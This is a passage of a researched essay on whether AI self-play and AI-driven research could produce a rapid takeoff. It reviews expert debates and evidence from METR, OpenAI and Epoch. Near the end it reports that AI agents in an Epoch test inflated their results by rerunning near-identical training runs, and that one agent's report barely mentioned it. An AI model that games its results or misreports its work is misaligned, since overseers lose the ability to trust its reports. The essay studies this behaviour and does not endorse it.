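Hanson answered that computer science has long produced simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. One new tool is therefore weak evidence about whether a single team could suddenly outdo everyone else across the whole economy. Hanson's *How Different AGI Software*, which discusses an earlier success at Go, makes the related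 point that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and big ones are rare. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists innovations that greatly improve a system among the evidence that could change his view.

Language models have since provided evidence on both positions. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo observed much the same pattern in GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple standard design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised systems. This is stronger evidence against Hanson than AlphaGo Zero was, because one model handled many kinds of task. Hanson's 2017 estimate that human-level AI might take centuries also looks much too slow. But the gains in language models came over years, as developers spent more on computing. Yudkowsky later wrote that the power of simple designs had surprised him and made it more plausible that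 AI would spend a period at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

### Autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, applied the AlphaZero comparison to language models in the discussion of Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He wrote that AlphaZero had autonomous learning because its weights kept improving as it trained, with no new human data. He argued that people have it too, since a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics.

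AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type to work at all, and it became superhuman within days. According to Byrnes, language models in 2023 had no comparable way to learn autonomously. Repeated training on the same text soon stopped helping, and he expected endless training on a model's own answers to go wrong. But he thought fast takeoff could follow if someone made autonomous learning work stably in a language model or a similarly general system.

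Byrnes was describing an AI that improves by accumulating knowledge, not one that designs a better AI. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by building on what others had learned. A system with autonomous learning could improve in the same way without a larger network or a new design.

To get from AlphaZero to rapid takeoff, the argument needs four premises, which Byrnes did not list himself:

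1. Stability: the loop keeps improving the model for a long time without collapsing or levelling off.
2. Generality: the improvement extends to most intellectual work, including work that no program can check.
3. Speed: the loop takes the model from roughly human level to far above it within days to months.
4. Surprise: the first version that works is far better than earlier methods, so no series of weaker versions prepares the way.

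Go is a poor guide to how fast self-play would produce progress in other fields, because playing Go requires only computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. If each game had instead been a laboratory experiment lasting one day, 10,000 laboratories working in parallel would have needed 490 days.

Even in AI research, waiting for results can cancel much of the benefit of thinking faster. One participant in the 2023 discussion imagined a person who takes a week to choose an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour to choose one with a 75% chance. If each experiment takes three weeks to run, the person averages one success about every 56 days and the AI one about every 28, so the AI is only twice as productive. Byrnes replied that the example is about how quickly a system finishes one task, while he was concerned with what it permanently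 learns. But the delay also slows learning when the lesson depends on the experiment's result.

### Where the feedback would come from

Quintin Pope's main objection was about generality. He thought autonomous learning, like his self-grading loop, could go no further than the model's ability to judge its own answers. Answers in games and formal mathematics can be checked easily and reliably, but he expected most other fields to lack such a way to check them.

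Pope also rejected human evolution as a precedent for a sudden leap. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans became able to pass on much more, which produced very rapid progress by evolutionary standards. AI developers already transfer large amounts of human knowledge into their models, so Pope did not expect an equivalent leap. He allowed for fast takeoff by other routes, though, such as AI speeding up AI research or gathering new biological data much faster than people can.

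Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, replied that passing on ideas is only one part of progress. Science and evolution both generate new variations, select the better ones, and build further variations on those. Byrnes thought publicly available models did not yet combine all three to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake mid-answer without removing the mistaken belief from its weights, whereas a healthy science leaves the mistake out of the next textbook.

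The selection step can use experiments or what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. People built modern mathematics without proof-checking programs, and their discernment improved with practice. Discernment also works in law, business and philosophy, where no program can check the answers. Byrnes argued that it determines how much a researcher learns from an experiment, which is why some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements. The number of new experiments an AI ran would therefore be a poor measure of how much it had learned.

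Byrnes himself raised the objection that fields relying mainly on discernment, such as moral philosophy, often seem to make little progress. He thought this was partly true but overstated. Mathematicians are still good evidence that judgment can improve without an outside check. Among language models, DeepSeek's proof judge comes closest to improving this way, although mathematicians graded its first examples. Simpler self-grading loops stalled within a few rounds.

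In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer gwern described how OpenAI might already have a loop that kept improving. It used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer:

1. The model works on hard problems at length until some attempts succeed.
2. The developers keep the successful attempts and cut out the dead ends.
3. The next model trains on these shortened solutions, so it can reach similar answers with less work.
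4. The stronger model then attempts harder problems.

The long attempts serve the same purpose as AlphaGo Zero's lookahead search. With a fixed model, searching for longer soon brings little further benefit, but here each search helps train a better model. gwern compared the progress from one model to the next to AlphaGo's rating curve, which "just keeps going up". A company might gain more by using its strongest model to make training data than by selling access to it. If so, outsiders would not see the intermediate models, and gradual progress could look like a jump.

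gwern did not think that OpenAI had achieved human-level general AI or was about to. Until "real far transfer" appeared, meaning improvement on tasks very different from those in training, the method might turn out to give a single large boost followed by normal progress.

One participant asked where feedback would come from outside simple programs, formal proofs and other problems with easily checked solutions. Another suggested grading a summary by how well a model could reconstruct the book from it, but that would reward detail, and a good summary leaves most details out. A further suggestion was a model that scores each step of the reasoning. The sceptic answered that the loop could not then go beyond what the scoring model knew. This repeats the disagreement between Pope and Byrnes over whether a judge can improve beyond its starting knowledge.

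The loop might not have to be general. Another commenter argued that a system superhuman only at mathematics, programming and robotics could help build more computers, which people could use to tackle skills that are harder to check, such as persuasion. That would weaken the generality premise, but it would also make a takeoff within days less likely, because building computers takes time.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubted self-play's generality for a different reason. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-play had interested him because it could create models from computing power without data. But he considered the older kind, in which agents compete, "too narrow", since it mainly teaches skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thought related forms were still in use, including debate and model judges rewarded for finding mistakes.

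The game experiments partly support him, since self-play added little once a model had learned from a good teacher. But base models also improved on tests other than games, so the benefit extends beyond strategy. His criticism also applies less to loops in which a model sets its own programming or mathematics problems, because these train the skills directly.

### Whether the gain would come as a jump

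Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the surprise premise in the 2023 discussion. He saw autonomous learning as another way to turn computing power into ability, then less efficient than predicting human text. Developers had little reason to perfect it while text was plentiful. He guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that if text ran short they would need less than 100 times as much computing power, and perhaps only about five times as much.

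On his account, a jump would require an unusual sequence of events. Human data would run out, and for years nobody would find a workable form of autonomous learning, while developers kept adding computers. Then someone would find a method that worked extremely well before anyone had found one that worked moderately well. This could have the same effect as suddenly having 100 times more computing power.

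Greenblatt pointed out that this story applies equally to any large improvement in algorithms, so autonomous learning is not special here. How abruptly AI changes depends on the size of each improvement. Suppose that better methods eventually make training 100 times as efficient. If one team finds the whole gain at once, AI could change abruptly. If researchers instead find four improvements of about 3.2 times each, a year apart, they reach the same total without a comparable jump.

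Byrnes answered by comparing two ways to spend a week designing an AI experiment. In the first, you read randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word. In the second, you follow promising leads, reread confusing passages and stop to think. The second is obviously better, which suggests that self-directed learning could be far more efficient than next-token prediction.

Greenblatt agreed about people, and also that a machine with human learning efficiency and a language model's capacity for training would lead to an extremely fast takeoff. Training on 10 trillion tokens, at one token per second, would give it about 317,000 years of experience. But he saw no reason to think that developers would reach this efficiency in one step.

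By 2025, Byrnes had come closer to agreeing with him. He still thought that a single training run with a better method might bring the change, but he bet on something "more gradual than literally a single run", with a transition of perhaps a couple of years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published later that year, Byrnes argued that a new kind of AI would need remarkably little computing power to train compared with language models. If he is right, the computers needed to train it already exist, and a takeoff would not have to wait for anyone to build more.

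Greenblatt replied that developers could get useful but weaker systems first by combining a new method with imitation of human text, and perhaps with existing language models. Byrnes thinks there would be little time for this, because making a method that does not rely on imitation useful at all takes almost as much work as making it superhuman.

The histories of Go and chess support Greenblatt on this point. AlphaGo Lee, which learned partly from human games, was beating champions before AlphaGo Zero existed, and Stockfish was superhuman at chess long before AlphaZero. Learning entirely from self-play produced stronger players, but it did not produce the first superhuman play in either game. AlphaGo Zero's training curve shows a rise from random play in days, but on its own it leaves out the strong programs that came before.

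The table sets out the positions that the six took up to 2025.

| | Stability | Generality | Speed | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Not discussed for language models | Expects simple designs to work in many fields | Accepts | Accepts |
| Byrnes | Expects it eventually | Accepts, through discernment | Accepts | Expects a transition of perhaps two years |
| gwern | Thought OpenAI might be close | Unsure without far transfer | Saw steady gains between models | Thought companies might hide the intermediate steps |
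| Hanson | Not discussed | Disputes | Disputes for one system across the economy | Disputes |
| Pope | Accepts where a good judge exists | Disputes for most fields | Allows it through AI research or new data | Sees no precedent in evolution |
| Greenblatt | Expects ordinary research to achieve it | Not his main objection | Expected slow progress at first | Disputes |

Surprise is the least necessary of the four premises for rapid takeoff. A self-play loop could become efficient gradually over several years and, once it was efficient enough, still improve quickly through the range above human ability. Without surprise, people would have more warning, and strong AI would already exist when the final rise began.

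### Greenblatt's forecast for theorem proving

Greenblatt also wrote in 2023 that it would not be very hard to set up language models to improve at some kinds of mathematics "without clear limits", using self-play with theorem proving. He expected them to improve much more slowly than people do, and probably considerably more slowly than models trained on high-quality human data.

He was right that the loop could work. Several teams have built one, and by 2025 Byrnes accepted that proof checkers had given AI a form of autonomous learning in mathematics. The claim that the loop has no clear limits is more doubtful. Bailey and colleagues' long training run seemed to be approaching a ceiling, though that ceiling depended on the training method.

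Whether progress was slow depends on how one measures it. The solver in that run made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, which is very inefficient by human standards. But computers can make them quickly and in parallel, and takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. By August 2026, AI systems were finding counterexamples to significant mathematical conjectures, and their results have become much stronger since. "Slow" was a poor forecast for AI mathematics as a whole, but it could still be right about self-play, because we can't tell from these successes how much the systems learned from problems they set themselves.

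It is also still unclear how self-play compares with training on human data. The game experiments found small gains from self-play after imitation, which fits Greenblatt's expectation, but a fair test would compare the two methods on theorem proving, using the same model and computing budget.

### What changed by 2026

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would plateau. He said they could keep improving at some things indefinitely, as chess programs do. He admitted he was somewhat surprised by how much they could do, but he still expected them to fall short of people at building new ideas on other new ideas over long periods.

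To illustrate this, he imagined millions of language models shut in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore. He doubted they would develop science as humans did. The models had no good way to move their discoveries into their weights, so the discoveries would have to stay in the context window, the limited text a model can work with at one time. The interviewer suggested a process that takes notes on the model's work and starts a new training run every few days.

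Byrnes had addressed a similar proposal in an online exchange, in which a model would think for a while, write down its conclusions and train only on those. He thought this might help a little at first, but that some conclusions would be wrong, and that training would make the model more confident in them, leading to further mistakes.

Training on everything the model writes would not work either. If a model trains perfectly on a very large sample of its own text, generated at its normal temperature, nothing changes, because it already predicts that text as well as possible. Sampling at a lower temperature makes its output less varied. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% shift to 69% and 31%. Repeating the process gives 84% and 16%, then 96% and 4%, even if the second token was better. The loop needs some way to select better text, so Byrnes's doubt is strongest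 for subjects without reliable outside checks.

Greenblatt now expects very fast progress, but mainly from AI doing AI research. He debated this with Patel in August 2026 on *Ryan Greenblatt*, an episode of Patel's podcast. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median estimate is that four or five years of progress would then take one year, and that AI would probably surpass people at every job within about a year after the automation. That is a little slower than rapid takeoff, strictly defined as taking days to months, but far faster than he expected in 2023 from self-play.

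His argument does not need a sudden discovery. A company can reward a model for training a small network to a fixed standard in less time, and the result is easy to measure. If the goal is to double the speed, the model can tell when it is halfway there, whereas it is often hard to tell how close an unfinished proof is to completion. Improvements to AI training can usually be combined without interfering with each other. Hanson may be right that most innovations are small, but progress could still be very fast if AI systems found enough of them.

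The amount of progress required is a reason for caution about rapid takeoff. Greenblatt put the training computation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at a little over 1,000 times that of GPT-3. Repeating such an advance in one year, without a similar increase in computing power, would require better methods to make up most of the difference. He estimated that five years of overall progress would take about eight years' worth of improvement in algorithms. He also thought that AI might struggle to plan the largest experiments, because developers can run only a few of them, which leaves few chances to learn.

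Patel doubted that practice on checkable tasks would teach a model to run a company or persuade a politician. AI companies spend billions of dollars on material from human experts, which he took as a sign that models need examples from each field. Greenblatt replied that the companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing. Patel pointed out that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Greenblatt's better argument was that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference to progress.

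Greenblatt expects models to learn how to learn an unfamiliar job. He estimated that after an hour with a large codebase, a current model can understand it about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, but not as well as someone with two years of experience on it. If training extended that skill to other kinds of work, a model would not need examples from every profession in advance.

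After the debate, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made a "pretty good case" that such a speedup was plausible. They still disagreed about how far skills would transfer from checkable work to everything else, a question gwern had also left open in 2025. Greenblatt's evidence is that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even in subjects that are hard to check. But those models also had more human text and expert examples to learn from, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from transfer. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, give one extra practice on checkable tasks only, and compare them on work that neither had practised.

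## How fast self-improvement has been measured to go

A self-improving loop can raise a model's score in every round and still be slowing down. One way to check is to compare each round's gain with the one before it. Let r be the ratio between them, and suppose the first round adds 10 points. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or 10 × n if r is exactly 1.

| Rounds | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
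|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 100 | 259.6 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 200 | 1,866.9 |

With r = 0.8, the total never passes 50 points. With r = 1, progress is steady, and above 1 it accelerates.

Rounds may also get shorter. Suppose r is 0.8, the first round takes 10 days, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The gain per day rises from 1 point in the first round to 1.6 in the second and 2.56 in the third, and it keeps rising until shortly before the gains run out. The total still stops at 50 points, in less than 20 days.

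Benchmark points are a poor unit for this test. If a model's score rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%, the second gain is half the first, so r is 0.5. But each round halved the number of errors, which looks like steady progress. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so r must eventually fall below 1 on any fixed benchmark, even if the model keeps improving at other things.

Shrinking gains over a few rounds also can't prove that a ceiling exists. If round n adds 10/n points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, but the total passes 50 points in round 83 and keeps growing without limit. The S-curve fitted to the long theorem-proving run can't prove that there is a ceiling either, because its formula assumes one.

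### Two different loops

"Self-improvement" can refer to two loops. In the first, a model trains on data it made, as in all the self-play systems so far. In the second, AI systems do the research that produces the next model, by writing code, running experiments and proposing new methods. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and counted 340 on training loops and 139 on automated research.

Self-play and AI-assisted model development are separate loops that can progress at different rates, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Self-play could stall after three rounds while AI agents sped up every other part of model development, or a company could find a self-play method that never levels off without AI helping to invent it. Progress in one loop can also speed up the other. For example, a research agent might discover a better way for models to train themselves.

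### Gains per round in self-play

Several published runs report enough scores to estimate r for the first loop. The table uses average benchmark scores in percentage points, except in the last row, which uses the share of wins against GPT-4 Turbo. Where a paper reports only totals over several rounds, the ratio is the constant r that would produce those totals.

| Method and model size | Early gain | Later gain | r |
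|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, 7 billion weights | 2.66 in round 1 | 1.32 in round 2 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial Taboo, 7 billion | 1.47 in round 1 | 0.89 over rounds 2 and 3 | 0.42 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 5.48 in round 1 | 0.38 in round 2, 0.63 in round 3 | 0.07, then 1.66 |
| R-Diverse, 4 billion | 8.10 over rounds 1 to 3 | 1.91 over rounds 4 and 5 | 0.67 |
| R-Diverse, 8 billion | 6.22 over rounds 1 to 3 | 1.06 over rounds 4 and 5 | 0.59 |
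| Self-rewarding model, 70 billion | 5.44 in round 1 | 5.06 in round 2 | 0.93 |

SPIN fits the simple model well. With r = 0.50, its third and fourth rounds should have added a total of about 0.99 points, and they added 1.04. For R-Diverse, a constant ratio would cap scores at about 54% for the smaller language model and 57% for the larger one, only one or two points above their scores after five rounds.

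R-Zero's second ratio is above 1, but gains of 0.38 and 0.63 points are too small to show acceleration, and the model's scores later fell.

The self-rewarding model came closest to steady progress, but longer answers may have inflated its wins. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell over the same two rounds, leaving no gain to compare on that measure. The value of r can therefore depend entirely on which test is used.

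Changing the unit makes little difference for the other runs. Measuring progress by the proportional fall in errors raises SPIN's ratio only from 0.50 to 0.52, because its scores changed so little. R-Zero's rounds did not get much shorter, since the setter wrote 8,000 questions in each one.

These runs therefore suggest diminishing returns, at least for small models over a few rounds. Larger models might gain more, as they did in *Absolute Zero*, but we can't tell from a larger total gain in one run whether their gains would shrink more slowly from round to round.

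### What is known about frontier models

Much less is publicly known about self-play in the most capable models. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company the year before, told Dwarkesh Patel that language models had no equivalent of self-play, though he expected one to come. He probably meant that nothing like AlphaGo Zero's self-play was driving progress in the leading models, since *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* had already applied self-play to language models earlier that year.

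At least one leading company has since used self-play in a major model. OpenAI helped train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks through a contest between attackers and defenders. DeepSeek also trained its mathematical proof writer and judge together. Neither project shows whether self-play could keep raising a frontier model's general ability.

Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see only the work that the companies choose to publish, which hides the most advanced methods. A company with a loop that kept improving would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it, so the lack of published evidence is only weak evidence that no such loop exists.

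### How much research AI systems do

The companies have published more about the second loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In October, agents completed unaided 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

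Doubling in seven months is fast, but two figures cannot show acceleration, because they give only one gain and calculating r requires at least two in a row. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers choose which ones to give the agents. They may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not changed, or they may have started assigning harder tasks, which would lower it.

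A higher success rate also speeds up research less than one might expect. If agents could do 23% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.30 times as fast. At 46%, it would go 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) makes the same general point, that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

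That September post reports that by mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also notes that its available computing power had grown substantially, which may explain part of the rise in the number of experiments.

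Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That would be a large effect, but far smaller than the eightfold rise in code. Another METR note found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the software repairs that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

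### Whether Anthropic's progress has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also tried to measure how fast models were improving, using internal performance data, records of computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

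Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup in AI progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On a simple reading, progress without that assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

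Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, METR was able to disclose the redactions and which findings depended on the missing evidence. It also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered one such alternative in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. On this index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The pace was roughly steady before and after each change. Agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first change, so nostalgebraist suggests the second may be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving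 later at Anthropic.

This matters for r because a single speedup and a compounding one can look alike at first. Suppose one company gains 10 points in each of two periods and then 20 in each of the next four. Another gains 10 points in the first period, and each later gain is 20% larger than the last. After six periods, their totals are 100 and about 99. Over the next six periods, the first company gains 120 points and the second about 297. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extrapolates to superintelligence within a year, but only on the assumption that the acceleration compounds.

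Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found a similar acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. A separate index, based on coding tasks that allowed no outside tools and only five attempts, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such tasks. How fast models appear to improve therefore depends partly on whether the tests resemble the tasks companies train them for.

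### The faster fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made public OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models in that record. OpenAI had tested them on its own code, which it kept out of training.

The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% after it. METR adds that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

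The ratio is so large partly because the measure changed so slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. Together, the two fitted lines imply an average fall of roughly 0.05 a year since late 2022, and the recent rate is only about three times that.

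In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power could then explain the recent acceleration without any contribution from AIs doing research. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. If it is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

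The measurement may exaggerate the change. OpenAI admits it had little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for the switch, they could understate the earlier progress and make the later fall look steeper by comparison.

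Even an accurate pretraining loss curve would reveal little about self-play. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Most of the loops in which models set and solve problems belong to that stage, so their success or failure would not change the curve.

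OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, but two broader capability indexes, the ECI and the MCI, do not. In early December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever its cause, the mismatch is a reason not to read "seven times faster" as a statement about general ability.

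### Whether AI can invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether AI can do research alone, which is harder than speeding it up. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, so the agents' task was to do AI research that would improve how models teach themselves.

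GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for time and excluding improper gains. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 points above the true score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. In a research loop without people, a later model might build on gains that never existed.

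Newer models, which probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Evidently, these models still had difficulty implementing a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

The test covers a single invention, and its standard is demanding because Epoch chose an idea that had succeeded, while human researchers also try many that fail. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents handled the engineering of unpublished research projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. The paper's explanation is that agents do well when success is easy to verify, which is not the case in much of AI research.

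### What the surveys conclude

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (September 2026), Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues reviewed evidence on both loops and concluded that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They wrote that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". A system can retain any change that brings a gain, but its improvement accelerates only if the gains grow.

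In July, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work they reviewed improves a system against a fixed outside standard, with people still checking the outcome. They found few loops that run without people and also change their own standard of success. Both surveys cover published research, so they could easily miss progress inside the companies.

OpenAI's 46% figure, METR's studies of Anthropic and of pretraining loss, and Epoch's test all appeared after the September survey. None of them measures self-play, but they make acceleration in AI research much more likely than the survey alone would suggest, and METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that AI caused some of it. "Reliably" is still too strong a word, because METR's range runs from barely faster to nearly three times as fast, the cause is in dispute, and people were still choosing the research directions. A one-off doubling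 would fit the published data about as well as the start of a compounding trend. Measurements from the next few generations of models could distinguish the two if METR or another evaluator uses the same tests each time and accounts for changes in computing power.
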